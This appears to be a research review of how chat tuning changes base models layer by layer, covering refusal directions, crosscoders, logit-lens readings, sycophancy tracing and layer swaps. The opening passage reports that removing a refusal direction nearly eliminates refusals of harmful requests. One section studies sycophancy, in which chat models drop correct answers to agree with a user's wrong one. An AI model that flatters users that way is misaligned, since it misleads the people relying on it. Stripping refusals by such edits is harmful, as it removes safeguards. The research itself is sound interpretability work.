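
The refusal direction did change between the base and chat models. Removing the chat model's own direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98 percent to 1 percent, while removing the base model's direction only cut them to 95 percent. Adding the base direction made the chat model refuse 8 percent of harmless requests, while adding its own made it refuse 100 percent. The base direction had a larger effect on another model, made from the same base by supervised fine-tuning alone, which refused 85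 percent of harmless requests when the direction was added.

Du and colleagues examined whether *entropy neurons* explain differences in confidence between base and chat models. These neurons, in the last layer, make the model's predictions more or less confident without changing which token ranks first. The base and chat models had largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar properties, so the difference in confidence must have another cause, even though these neurons seem best suited to produce it.

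### Chat-specific features at the middle layer

The strongest evidence against a purely late difference comes from layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, halfway through its 26 layers. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained a *crosscoder* there, an autoencoder that rebuilds both models' states at once:

base state ≈ constant + the sum, over features j, of f_j × d_j^base

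chat state ≈ constant + the sum, over features j, of f_j × d_j^chat

Each feature has one strength, f_j, shared by both models, but a separate vector for each model. If a feature's vector for the base model shrinks to nearly zero, the feature appears to be exclusive to the chat model.

The original training method made many features look exclusive to one model when they were not. It penalizes the lengths of the vectors, which can push a base vector to zero when a concept is only weaker in the base model. It can also represent one shared concept with different features in the two models. Minder and colleagues replaced the penalty with a rule that keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text. Most of the features that still appeared chat-only were in fact specific to the chat model and had clear meanings. Some activated on requests for harmful instructions, others on false statements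 by the user or questions about the model's own feelings.

To test whether the middle-layer difference matters, researchers added the features' chat-specific contributions to the base model's state at layer 13 and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Without any addition, the output had a substantial KL divergence from the chat model's normal output. Adding the contributions of all the crosscoder's features reduced this divergence by 59 percent over whole replies and 78 percent over the second to tenth tokens. On those early tokens, the more chat-specific half of a set of 3,176 features reduced it by 50 percent, and the less specific half by 6 percent.

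The chat model's late layers therefore depend on something that the base model's middle layers don't provide. Differences in the late layers may also matter, but the experiment didn't test this because every run used the chat model's late layers.

Much of the difference was at the chat template's control tokens, where 40 percent of the chat-only features were mainly active. Using the chat model's actual states at these tokens and the base model's states everywhere else worked as well as or slightly better than adding the more specific half of the chat-only features at every position.

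In the later *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, the same team subtracted the base model's activations from the chat model's and trained an autoencoder directly on the difference. Its reconstruction closed 88 percent of the gap in KL divergence, compared with 60 percent for the crosscoder. The crosscoder's reconstruction error also closed 60 percent, so the crosscoder had missed a lot that affects behavior.

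These results leave open whether post-training creates new features. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that responds in new contexts. Feature drift would explain most of what they found, and the refusal test supports it. But a base autoencoder explains chat activations slightly less well than base ones, and new features could be in the part it misses. The team also searched for chat-specific features with a base autoencoder on the same Gemma pair, but couldn't interpret those they found. One of several possible reasons is that their autoencoder had been trained on a mixture of web text and conversations.

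### Reading a fine-tune's subject from the middle layer

Differences in middle-layer activations can reveal what a model was fine-tuned on, even when the input text is unrelated. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) introduced the *Activation Difference Lens*. The method runs the original and fine-tuned models on the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts, subtracts the original model's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's, and averages the differences at each position. It then decodes each average into tokens, or adds it to the fine-tuned model's activations while that model generates text. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences, the decoded tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

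An AI agent used these results to guess what each of 33 narrowly fine-tuned models had been trained on. It could also ask the models up to five questions, and it identified the general subject in 91 percent of cases. An agent that could ask 50 questions but did not have the results identified it in 39 percent.

The traces appear to be a form of overfitting. Every training text shared the same subject, so a model could improve by representing that subject all the time. Removing the average activation difference made three fine-tuned models worse on their training texts and made two of them better on ordinary text. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training texts greatly weakened the traces.

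Chat tuning, which uses far more varied data, left minimal or no traces of this kind. Averaging over unrelated text detects only what fine-tuning adds regardless of the text. A feature that responds to dangerous requests would barely affect the average, because few web texts begin with such a request. The Activation Difference Lens thus shows that a middle layer can hold a readable difference, but the evidence that chat models have such differences comes from the crosscoders and difference autoencoders.

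### How a small difference can matter

A base state and a chat state can be very similar overall but differ in an important way, because a similarity score combines all directions, while a later layer may respond to only one. Suppose the base state is (100, 0) and the chat state is (100, 10), where the second number represents whether the user has asked for something dangerous. Their cosine similarity is 0.995, and the second number accounts for only about 1 percent of the chat state's squared length. But a later layer that uses only the second number could produce entirely different outputs for the two states.

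An autoencoder that failed to reconstruct this number would leave only 1 percent of the squared length unexplained. Nearest neighbors might not change either, if the texts differ mostly in the first number. If the chat model's activations contained the 10 on every text, CKA would still be exactly 1.

Averaging over positions can hide differences in activations, as it does in lens readings. If five template tokens in a 500-token conversation have a cosine similarity of 0.5 and all the others 0.99, the average is 0.985. Zhao and colleagues averaged the states over all the tokens in a text before computing CKA, so their high middle-layer scores could easily hide a large change at a few control tokens. Reporting template tokens, the start of the reply and the rest of the text separately would reveal such a change.

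Some large differences may have little effect on behavior. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* suggests that part of the difference at layer 13 is noise that doesn't affect the output. A difference autoencoder with only 2,304 features explained 76 percent of the variation in the difference and closed 82 percent of the KL gap. So the unexplained quarter had somewhat less effect than its size would suggest. But the two percentages measure different things, and one small model is weak evidence for a general rule.

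## How the depth varies with refusals, formatting and other outputs

The depth at which a base model and its chat model diverge depends on the text they are about to generate. A chat model's predictions for the wording of a refusal may settle only in the last quarter of its layers, although its middle layers already hold information that shapes the wording. Answers to multiple-choice questions can emerge near the middle. But most measurements for particular kinds of output cover only the chat model, so they show where its predictions settle but not whether post-training moved that point.

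### Which tokens differ

Post-training leaves most tokens unchanged. *Logit Grafting* (2026) isolates its effect by subtracting a small base model's logits from those of its post-trained version, then adding the difference to a larger model's logits as that model writes:

new logits = z_large + α × (z_small, post-trained − z_small, base)

The number α sets the strength of the added difference. Adding the difference changed only 4 to 13 percent of the generated tokens, mostly at positions where the model was uncertain. But on math benchmarks, adding the difference from a 1.5-billion-parameter pair closed 84 to 92 percent of the accuracy gap between a 7-billion-parameter base model and its fully post-trained version.

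Changes in the top token concentrate at uncertain positions partly because a shift in logits can only reverse a lead smaller than the shift. Suppose post-training raises the logit of token B by 1 relative to token A at every position. B overtakes A where A led by 0.5, but A stays ahead where it led by 5. Post-training could therefore shift the logits equally everywhere and still change the top token only where the base model was uncertain. For the same reason, a lens study that tracks top tokens will find most of its differences at uncertain positions.

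The share of changed tokens also depends on the training method. *The Imitation Game* (2026), a study of training models to reason with code, ranked each of the trained model's tokens in the base model's predictions, as Lin and colleagues did. After supervised fine-tuning, the trained model's token ranked first in the base model's predictions at 78.9 percent of positions and below third at 5.5 percent. Many of the shifted tokens were formatting or descriptive words. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, changed the predictions much less.

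Later stages of post-training follow the same pattern. *ACLArena* (2026) scored one fixed sequence of tokens with each later checkpoint. Where the first checkpoint had been confident, nearly all of its top tokens remained on top after every further stage. Almost all the change occurred at the small share of positions where it had been uncertain. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) likewise found that a Qwen3 base model and a Qwen3 reasoning model disagreed at few positions on math problems. The disagreements came mostly early in the text, where the base model was uncertain, and often involved words about planning the solution. However, the base model had 0.6 billion parameters and the reasoning model had 8 billion, so some of the disagreement may come from the difference in size.

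A base model and its chat model often disagree at the first token they generate. Zhou (2026), in *Instruction Tuning Changes How Upstream State Conditions Late Readout*, gave five pairs of models the same 600 prompts without a chat template: 300 conversations, 150 formatting instructions and 150 safety prompts. Each model always chose its most likely token, and Zhou recorded where the two models in each pair first differed.

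| Pair | First disagreement at the first token | At the fourth token or later |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.3% | 28.0% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 48.7% | 35.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 30.8% | 31.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 60.1% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 46.4% | 39.4% |

On almost every prompt, the two models disagreed within 128 tokens, and not only about style. When asked what causes the seasons, the OLMo 2 base model chose "axis" where its chat model chose "tilt". Zhou sorted the first disagreements by type and found that most concerned content, instructions, safety or the shape of the response, rather than surface formatting alone.

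Refusals show the strongest concentration of divergence at the start of a reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi and colleagues (2024) ran fixed answers to harmful requests through chat models and their base models and computed the KL divergence at each position. The divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than over the rest. "Deep" in the title refers to how far into the reply a token is. Because the measurement compares only final predictions, it shows which positions are worth examining with a lens, but not at which layers the models diverge.

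Differences in confidence depend on who is speaking as well as on position. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) simulated conversations on 30 open-ended topics and measured the entropy of post-trained models' predictions. Entropy was low when the model wrote the assistant's turns and clearly higher on the user's turns. A comparison that uses only user messages or web text could miss much of the confidence that post-training adds. This may be one reason Zhou's convergence gap nearly disappeared on replies the base models wrote.

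### The words of a refusal

Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, used the logit lens to find the layer at which the words of a refusal become a chat model's top prediction. They studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. They took 17 refusals of harmful requests, all of which opened with "I'm sorry, but I". In each, they tracked "sorry" and the token right after this opening, which was "cannot" or the start of "can't" or "don't".

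| Token | Top-ranked at block 18 | At block 22 | At the final block |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sorry" | 0 of 17 | 14 of 17 | 17 of 17 |
| Start of the refusal clause | 0 of 17 | 10 of 17 | 15 of 17 |

"Sorry" always first became the top token at block 22 or 23. The depth varied much more for the start of the refusal clause, which first reached the top between blocks 19 and 27 in nine of the ten replies that Howard and colleagues plotted individually. At the final block, the lens matched the model's output in only 15 of 17 cases. It should have matched all 17, because the model had supposedly written its top token each time, so the readings may not reproduce the conditions of generation exactly.

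These depths describe the wording of a refusal rather than the choice to refuse. When the lens reads "sorry", the text already contains "I'm", which leaves few likely continuations. The model committed to its response earlier, at the end of the prompt, where it chose "I". The depth of "I" wouldn't show where the model chose to refuse either, because "I" also begins "I'm happy to help". Howard and colleagues say that their readings don't identify the point where the model decides to refuse.

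The readings also don't show what post-training changed, because the researchers applied the lens only to the chat model. Since "I'm sorry, but I" is common in ordinary English, a base model given the same refusals as input might also rank "sorry" first from about block 22. The late depth would then reflect how Qwen models produce words more than it reflects chat training. Running the base model on the 17 replies would test this and take little compute.

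Some refusals also begin late in the text. Among 8,512 refusals from seven chat models, Howard and colleagues found only 31 that opened as if to help and then declined, typically 22 tokens into the reply. Classifying replies by their first token alone would mislabel these as helpful answers.

### Earlier signs of a refusal

Information about a harmful request is available well before the words of the refusal. Howard and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the chat model's state at the last token of the prompt to sort harmful requests into ten categories, such as violence and privacy. They scored the classifiers by AUROC, the probability of ranking a request in a category above one outside it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average AUROC was already 0.903 at block 0 and reached 0.937 at block 22.

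A score of 0.903 after a single block probably reflects the words in the prompt more than any judgment about them. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) controls for this by also training classifiers on the question's text alone. Only the margin over the best of these classifiers counts as evidence about the model's internal state.

Kazei studied a different kind of refusal, in which a chat model declines to answer because it doesn't know a fact. Qwen3-1.7B refused 147 of 784 questions and answered 402 wrongly. A classifier trained on the model's internal state at the end of the prompt was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the best text-only classifier at predicting whether the model would refuse or answer wrongly. The classifier's accuracy rose with depth and peaked at the deepest layer. Refusals and wrong answers were thoroughly mixed at layer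 14, but by layer 28 the refusals formed a separate cluster.

When Kazei forced Qwen3-1.7B to begin its reply with the usual opening of its refusals, only about a third of the replies were refusals. In the rest, the model went on to offer an answer. The layer at which such an opening becomes the top prediction is therefore a poor guide to the layer at which refusal is determined.

The middle layers can determine how a model phrases its refusal. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, studied the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, which usually refuses dangerous requests by mentioning harm and refuses requests for its hidden instructions by describing itself as a language model. At layer 20 of 42, they took the direction that separates dangerous requests from ordinary questions and added it to the model's activations on requests for hidden instructions. The model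 still mostly refused, but words and phrases about danger or illegality rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. With a random direction of the same size, the rate was 2.16 or below.

Khindkar and Povarova found that the features associated with dangerous requests hardly affected refusals at layer 9 but clearly affected them at layers 20 and 31. At layer 31, the features also affected refusals to reveal hidden instructions. The researchers take this as a sign that layer 31 handles refusal language in general, while layer 20 still distinguishes the type of request. Each test used only 10 to 20 prompts of each type, so the difference between layers is suggestive at best.

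Layer 20 is just under halfway through Gemma 2 9B, whereas "sorry" reached the top in Qwen about four fifths of the way through. The models and measurements differ, but the results are consistent with a sequence in which the middle layers represent what is wrong with a request and the later layers turn this into words. It is unclear how much of this sequence chat training created, because all the layer measurements above come from chat models. The main evidence comparing base and chat models on refusals is Du and colleagues' finding that the two have different refusal directions.

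### Reasoning models that begin with "Okay"

A reasoning model usually starts its written reasoning with an agreeable word, even when it goes on to refuse. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied the logit lens to such models at the start of their replies to harmful requests. In the last three layers of an 8-billion-parameter model, the leading tokens were as follows.

| Layer | Leading tokens and their probabilities |
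|---|---|
| 30 | "okay" 0.31, "Okay" 0.31, "Alright" 0.11 |
| 31 | "Okay" 0.64, "Alright" 0.21, "okay" 0.09 |
| 32 | "Okay" 0.55, "Alright" 0.45 |

"Okay" and "Alright" rose in the late layers, and "I" and "Sorry" fell, whether or not the reply went on to refuse. These layers affected how the model started its reasoning, but the opening word carried little information about whether it would refuse. A researcher who used the lens to compare this model with an ordinary chat model at the first token would see a large divergence in the late layers between "Okay" and "I'm sorry", even on requests that both models ended up refusing.

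Yang and colleagues applied the lens only to the reasoning models, but they also compared those models' internal states with those of ordinary chat models from the same families. They measured how far each state pointed along a set of refusal directions. The measurements for the two kinds of model partly matched while the models processed a harmful prompt, then separated sharply at the first generated token. Relative to the size of the measurements, the gap widened by 189 percent in the Llama 8B pair, 100 percent in the Qwen 14B pair and 20 percent in the Qwen 7B pair.

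The measure averages over all layers, so it can't show the depth at which the models separate. The models also didn't share the same preceding text, so part of the gap may come from their different first words. The Llama reasoning model showed a noticeable drop on harmless prompts too.

### A late drop with an earlier cause

An older experiment on GPT-2 most clearly explains how a difference between models can appear in late layers but start earlier. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee and colleagues (2024) used preference optimization to make GPT-2 medium produce less toxic text. They then took 295 prompts after which the original model's top prediction was a particular swear word, and used the logit lens to track that word's probability through the layers of both versions. The probability rose steeply in the later layers of the original model but much less in those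 of the trained version.

The weights that promote toxic words had barely changed. Most of them are in the *feed-forward* part of each layer, which processes each position separately. It consists of many neurons, and each adds to the residual stream an amount

f(k · x) × v

where x is the incoming state, k is the pattern the neuron responds to, v is the vector it writes, and f is close to zero when its input is negative. If v points toward a swear word, the neuron raises that word's probability whenever x matches k.

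Preference optimization changed x but barely changed k and v. Many earlier layers each shifted the state slightly, and together these shifts moved it away from the patterns that activate the toxic neurons. Suppose that k · x was 3 in the original model, and that each of 15 earlier layers now lowers it by 0.2. The neuron's input falls to zero, so it writes almost nothing. No single layer changed much, and the layer that contains the neuron need not have changed at all. The lens still shows the two models diverging at that layer, because that is where the original model adds the swear word and the trained one doesn't.

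Here the cause is spread over many layers, unlike in the earlier two-number example, where a single layer caused the hidden difference. The experiment examined both versions of the model, which few studies of particular outputs do. But GPT-2 medium is a small model from 2019, and the training taught it to avoid toxic text, not to hold a conversation. Whether current chat models suppress words in the same way is an open question.

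### Agreeing with the user

Chat models sometimes abandon a correct answer because the user has stated a wrong one. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* traces this effect across the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers used four-choice science questions that the model answered correctly on its own but got wrong when the user said, for example, "I believe the answer is (B)". The prompt supplied the start of the model's reply, so the next token had to be a letter.

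Under the logit lens, the probability of each of the four answer letters, counting only those letters, stayed near 25 percent through layer 16. After that, the probability of the correct letter rose sharply if the user had given no opinion, and the probability of the user's preferred letter rose if they had given one. Based on the logit lens alone, a reader would conclude that the opinion takes effect at layer 17.

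Activation patching showed an effect several layers earlier. The researchers replaced the state at the prompt's last token, one layer at a time, with the state from the run without an opinion. This began to restore the correct answer from about layer 12. As a control, they stated no opinion and swapped the letters of two answer choices, which gave the model a good reason to name a different letter. Patching then had almost no effect before layer 17. The user's opinion had therefore reached the last token about five layers before the model retrieved an answer, in a form that the lens could not decode into a letter.

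Much of the early effect came from a small set of *attention heads*, the separate units that make up each layer's attention. Switching these off greatly reduced agreement with wrong opinions and barely affected accuracy on questions that contained no such opinion. Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B showed the same separation in depth, although more of their heads were involved. These measurements all come from chat models, so we can't tell from them whether chat training created the early signal or only made later layers act on it.

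The answer letters became readable just past the middle of Llama, much earlier than "sorry" in Qwen, but part of this difference comes from the measure. The letter measure considered only the four answer letters and ignored all other tokens, while "sorry" had to outrank the entire vocabulary. A fair comparison would use the same model and measure for both.

### Moral judgments in base and chat pairs

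Studies of moral judgment more often examine both base and chat models. Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz, in *Decoded but Unused* (2026), studied how a model's verdict on an event changes when someone describes the event differently. A linear classifier could recover the description's moral framing from the base model's internal states, but the framing had a causal effect on judgment only in the chat model. At the same layer, the directions for framing and judgment were 8.4 times as closely aligned in the chat model as in the base model.

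The ratio of 8.4 doesn't measure how strong the alignment became. The alignment could have grown from 0.01 to 0.084, which is still almost nothing, or from 0.1 to 0.84. The causal result is more informative because it means that a representation can be present in both models at the same layer while only the chat model uses it for its answer. Finding the same information in both models therefore doesn't show that they process it the same way. Konrad and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning changed how the model reads out the framing and did not create the representation.

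*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds moral representations in models before any chat training. It covers seven base and chat pairs, from Mistral 7B to Llama 3.1 70B, and five kinds of moral concern. All seven base models had a direction for each of the five. A direction needed only an AUROC above 0.55 to count, but finding all five in every model is still good evidence that pretraining supplies these distinctions. Post-training changed their strength, but in five of the seven pairs it did not make the directions flip more often from one layer to the next.

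A third comparison suggests that chat training can change the strength of moral processing without changing where it happens in the model. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) measured how much each attention head contributed to a model's response to moral content. The table shows the change in the total effect from the base model to the chat model.

| Pair | Change in total effect |
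|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −48% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −46% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −14% |
| Gemma 2B | −13% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +13% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | +20% |

Each head's share of this total hardly changed. If three heads contribute 4, 3 and 3 in the base model and 2, 1.5 and 1.5 in the chat model, the total falls by half but each head keeps its share. Because each head belongs to one layer, stable shares also mean that the effect stays at about the same depths. Researchers who plotted only the raw effects by layer would find large differences between the smaller base and chat models and could easily mistake them for a change in depth.

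These results concern attention heads and directions, and none of them came from using a lens to read a moral verdict. They fit the idea that chat models keep the base model's moral distinctions but change how strongly those distinctions affect the answer. The layer at which the two models' verdicts first differ is still unknown.

### Facts and formatting

Du and colleagues' nearly identical maps for base and chat models suggest that post-training changes factual knowledge less than the way a model presents it. Confident predictions also tend to survive post-training, so well-known facts are less likely to change. For example, both models will normally have one strong candidate for the next word after "The capital of France is".

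Zhou tested formatting, knowledge and reasoning in one chat model, Gemma 3 4B, after replacing the feed-forward parts of its late layers with the base model's. The model's score fell from 39 to 28 out of 68 on formatting tasks and from 31 to 29 out of 60 on multiple-choice knowledge questions, but rose from 34 to 37 out of 40 on reasoning problems. Formatting therefore seems to depend more than knowledge or reasoning on how chat training changed the late layers, though the samples are small and Zhou chose this model because its late layers had the largest effects.

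No published study seems to compare base and chat models layer by layer on formatting tokens such as list markers, markdown symbols or the end-of-turn marker, so the evidence is indirect. Zhou lists format adherence among the behaviors that future work should compare with the convergence gap.

Part of the formatting difference between base and chat models comes from features in the last layers. Zhou trained crosscoders on the feed-forward outputs of the final two or three layers in pairs of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. Ten of the features that affected the choice between the base and chat models' tokens had labels such as paragraph breaks, list openings and answer boundaries. Formatting information evidently reaches the last layers, but the crosscoders covered no other layers, so they can't show whether it first appears there. An automated system wrote the labels, and Zhou uses them only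 as descriptions.

Comparing the two models at the end of a reply would also require accounting for their different stopping tokens. Suppose the base model gives its end-of-text token a probability of 0.6, the chat model gives its end-of-turn marker 0.6, and the two agree on everything else. Their JS divergence is 0.6 × ln 2, or 0.42 nats, although both are equally likely to stop. Adding up each model's stopping-token probabilities before the comparison reduces the divergence to zero. List markers raise a similar problem, since a hyphen, an asterisk and the number 1 can all begin a list. Finding when each model becomes likely to start a list requires tracking the markers' combined probability. Their separate probabilities are needed only to study the choice among them.

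The model doesn't have to predict the template tokens that open each turn, so their probability under a lens is weak evidence about its behavior. These tokens matter because of the states the model builds at their positions, which held much of the chat-specific information in the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. A list marker that becomes the top prediction only in the last few layers could therefore depend on information the model stored at a template token halfway through the network.

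## Testing whether the late layers produce the difference

A lens shows where a difference between a base model and its chat model becomes readable, but not which layer computed it, because each layer's state includes what all the earlier layers added. To test whether the late layers produce the difference, researchers swap layers between the two models and measure how the predictions change. In ordinary chat models, the late layers produce part of the difference, but most of their effect seems to depend on a state that only the chat model's earlier layers supply.

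### Where an answer appears and where a change takes effect

As in the GPT-2 experiment on toxic text, a change can take effect many layers before a lens shows it. Nadaf (2026) measured this gap in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, using 12 simple tasks, such as giving a word's opposite, in three base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and their chat versions. For each task, Nadaf took a model's average state after prompts with 15 worked examples and subtracted its average state after prompts with none. Adding this vector to a run without examples often made the model perform the task. The vectors worked best when added at layers 2 to 8, but the logit lens didn't show the right answers until layers 28 to 32.

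That comparison is somewhat biased against the lens, because the readings come from runs without the vector, when the model may not have been attempting the task. Nadaf's readings from runs with the vector are better evidence. On tasks where the lens had failed to show the answer, the vector changed what Llama and Gemma wrote but hardly changed their intermediate readings. In Mistral, it changed the intermediate readings a great deal.

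In other cases, researchers can read information from a state but can't control the output by changing it. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, trained linear classifiers to recover the carries in addition problems from the internal states of OLMo 3 7B. The classifiers were about equally accurate after supervised fine-tuning and after the final stage of post-training. Dalton then replaced the states of eight tokens at layer 27 with those from a problem with the opposite carry. In 64 pairs of problems, the model never gave the complete answer that the new carry implied, though Dalton may have replaced the wrong states.

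### Exchanging the feed-forward blocks

In *The Convergence Gap*, Zhou tested the late layers by swapping feed-forward blocks between the base and chat versions of five models. Each swap covered an early, middle or late window of about 40 percent of the layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has layers 0 to 31, the windows were layers 0 to 12, 9 to 21 and 19 to 31. The model that received the blocks kept its own attention, and the preceding text stayed fixed. The table shows how much each swap changed the convergence gap, in nats, over the last fifth of the layers.

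| Exchange | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat blocks into the base model | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.34 |
| Base blocks into the chat model | −0.10 | −0.23 | −0.51 |

Replacing the base model's late blocks with the chat model's made it settle later, and the reverse swap made the chat model settle earlier. All five pairs showed this pattern, but the size of the effect varied widely. The late chat blocks added 0.12 nats in Mistral 7B and 0.61 nats in Gemma 3 4B.

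Since the late layers are close to the output, almost any disturbance there might unsettle the predictions. Zhou therefore compared the real late blocks with random changes of matched size, using 120 prompts per model. The real blocks increased the gap by 0.327 nats and the random changes by 0.003, so the size of the change alone can't explain the result. However, this test is fairly easy to pass. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the few directions that separate the likely tokens, so it will usually have little effect on the predictions.

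The measurement also favors the late window because Zhou measured predictions in the last fifth of the layers, which lies inside that window and is directly altered by a late exchange. An early exchange can affect those predictions only if its influence survives the layers in between. Any exchange can also alter the final prediction, from which the gap is measured.

Zhou later audited the result on the same five pairs, using 600 prompts and six overlapping windows. The changes are again measured in nats over the last fifth of the layers.

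| Window | Chat blocks into the base model | Base blocks into the chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Half-width window before the late layers | −0.001 | −0.384 |
| Full late window | +0.070 | −0.625 |
| Front half of the late window | +0.008 | −0.352 |
| Center half | +0.022 | −0.352 |
| Final half | +0.050 | −0.443 |
| Final quarter | +0.033 | −0.347 |

The effect of putting late chat blocks into the base model fell from 0.34 to 0.07 nats, with a 95 percent interval from −0.05 to 0.19. The effect was clearer across the whole edited window, at 0.365 nats (0.108 to 0.629). The headline figure of 0.34 evidently depends on experimental details, so quoting it without the audit would be misleading.

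The opposite exchange, which put base blocks in the chat model's late window, reduced the chat model's gap by 0.625 nats, and the interval (0.201 to 1.076) excludes zero. This doesn't show that the effect is specific to the late layers, because base blocks placed just before the late window also reduced the gap by 0.384 nats, about as much as base blocks in half of the late window. Zhou concludes that the late feed-forward blocks had the most influence of the windows tested, but doesn't claim a sharp boundary or a self-contained module.

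Replacing a chat model's late blocks with base blocks also changes what it writes, as the lower formatting scores of Gemma 3 4B showed. In blind comparisons, judges preferred the unmodified chat model's replies on 94.7 percent of 225 prompts that tested its manner as an assistant, and on 93.3 percent of 75 safety and formatting prompts. Replacing the late blocks also lowered a separate score for assistant manner from 4.73 to 3.93, while replacing the early blocks gave a score of 4.75.

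General damage is an unlikely explanation, because the modified model's reasoning score did not fall. But the test can't show that the assistant's manner originates in the late blocks, because replacing them would do the same harm if earlier layers determined the manner and the late blocks turned it into words. Zhou also reports that inserting chat blocks into the base models produced less consistent behavior across the model families.

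The audit's results show the same asymmetry. Putting late base blocks into the chat model reliably undoes some of its late settling, but putting late chat blocks into the base model doesn't reliably create it. One plausible reason is that the chat model's late blocks depend on a state that the base model's earlier layers don't produce.

### Four combinations of earlier and late layers

Zhou tested this explanation in a cross-patching study that first appeared in May 2026 and was later revised and retitled *Same Targets, Different Computation*. The study swaps the complete late layers, including attention.

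The test takes place at the first position where the two models choose different tokens, as the OLMo 2 pair did with "tilt" and "axis". There, Zhou measures the margin between the two tokens:

margin = logit of the chat model's token − logit of the base model's token

Zhou then cuts both networks at about 60 percent of their depth, which is layer 19 of 32 in Llama. Either model's earlier layers can supply the state at the cut, and either model's late layers can finish the computation. All four combinations use the chat model's final normalization and unembedding, so a changed readout can't cause differences among them. The effect of the chat model's late layers can now be computed on each state:

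effect on base state = margin(base state, chat late layers) − margin(base state, base late layers)

effect on chat state = margin(chat state, chat late layers) − margin(chat state, base late layers)

interaction = effect on chat state − effect on base state

An interaction of zero means the late layers' change adds the same amount whichever state they receive. A positive interaction means the change adds more when they receive the chat model's own state.

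Zhou ran the test on the same five pairs and 600 prompts used to count first disagreements. The table gives average margins in logits, with the unmodified base model set to zero. Zhou reports the two late-layer effects and the total difference, and the remaining value follows by subtraction.

| Earlier layers | Base late layers | Chat late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | +0.76 |
| Chat | +2.55 | +4.99 |

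When the chat model's late layers receive the base model's state, they add 0.76 logits to the chat token's margin over the base token, which roughly doubles its odds. When they receive the chat model's own state, they add 2.44 logits, which multiplies the odds by more than 11. The interaction is 2.44 − 0.76, or 1.68 logits (1.60 to 1.76), so about two thirds of the late layers' effect in the chat model depends on computation in its earlier layers. The interaction was positive in every model pair, ranging from 1.25 logits in Llama 3.1 8B to 2.53 in Mistral 7B.

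The chat model's earlier layers make the largest separate contribution, 2.55 logits. Combined with the base model's late layers, they move the margin half the distance to the chat model's. The late layers' share of the total difference depends on the order of the exchange. They account for 15 percent if they change first and 49 percent if they change last.

These effects are large enough to change which token ranks first. The chat model's late layers raised the chat model's token to first place in 22 percent of cases when applied to the base model's state, and in 51 percent when applied to the chat model's state.

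Some of the interaction could come from greater confidence alone. Suppose the chat model's late layers double the margin that the base model's late layers produce. If that margin is −1 on base state and +1 on chat state, doubling makes it −2 and +2. Using the chat model's late layers therefore changes the margin by −1 on base state and +1 on chat state. The interaction is 2 logits, even though the late layers have learned nothing specific to the behavior.

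A second set of prompts, mostly knowledge and reasoning questions, produced this pattern of signs. The late layers' effect was −1.18 logits on base state, and the interaction was 1.81, which implies an effect of about +0.64 on chat state. But on the main prompts, the effect on base state was positive, which doubling can't explain. Zhou also found a positive interaction when the chat model's state at the cut did not yet favor its eventual token. Greater confidence may therefore contribute to the interaction but is unlikely to be the whole cause.

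### A math model whose late layers work on base state

Further training does not always make the late layers' effect depend on earlier computation. OpenMath2 is a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on math problems. On math prompts, OpenMath2's late layers added 3.43 logits when given the base model's state and 3.28 when given its own. The interaction was −0.15, with an interval that includes zero (−0.45 to 0.13). Instruction-tuned versions of Llama had an average interaction of 1.67 on the same kind of prompts.

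OpenMath2's late layers thus learned something substantial that works on a state from a model without the math training. This may be because the base model's earlier layers already do much of the necessary math and fine-tuning mainly improved how the late layers use it, though Zhou offers this only as an interpretation. Following instructions also requires a model to identify what kind of response the prompt calls for, and the base model's earlier layers may not do this in a form that the chat model's late layers can use.

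The near-zero result for OpenMath2 is less certain than it looks. When Zhou repeated the measurement over a continuation of eight further tokens, the interaction was −4.67 with OpenMath2's final normalization and unembedding, and +1.81 with the base model's. The main result for instruction-following models didn't depend on this choice in the five pairs, where the two readouts gave 1.68 and 1.70 on single tokens.

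Zhou also compared seven released models descended from the Llama 3.1 8B base, using one set of 1,400 prompts. The interaction ranged from −0.54 logits for OpenMath2 to +2.20 for the final version of Tulu 3, an openly documented chat model. As a control, Zhou trained two versions of the base model further, one on code and one on biomedical text. Both got better at predicting new text from their subject, but on the shared prompts the interaction was −0.002 for the code version and +0.018 for the biomedical version. The biomedical version's interaction reached 0.28 on biomedical prompts.

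In released chat models, the dependence grows with each stage of post-training. For OLMo 2, Zhou scored each checkpoint on the same pairs of tokens. The interaction was 40 percent of its final value after supervised fine-tuning and 85 percent after preference optimization. The figures for Tulu 3 were 29 and 84 percent. We can't tell from these figures what either method would do on its own, because each checkpoint builds on the previous one.

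### The same answers under familiar instructions and invented codes

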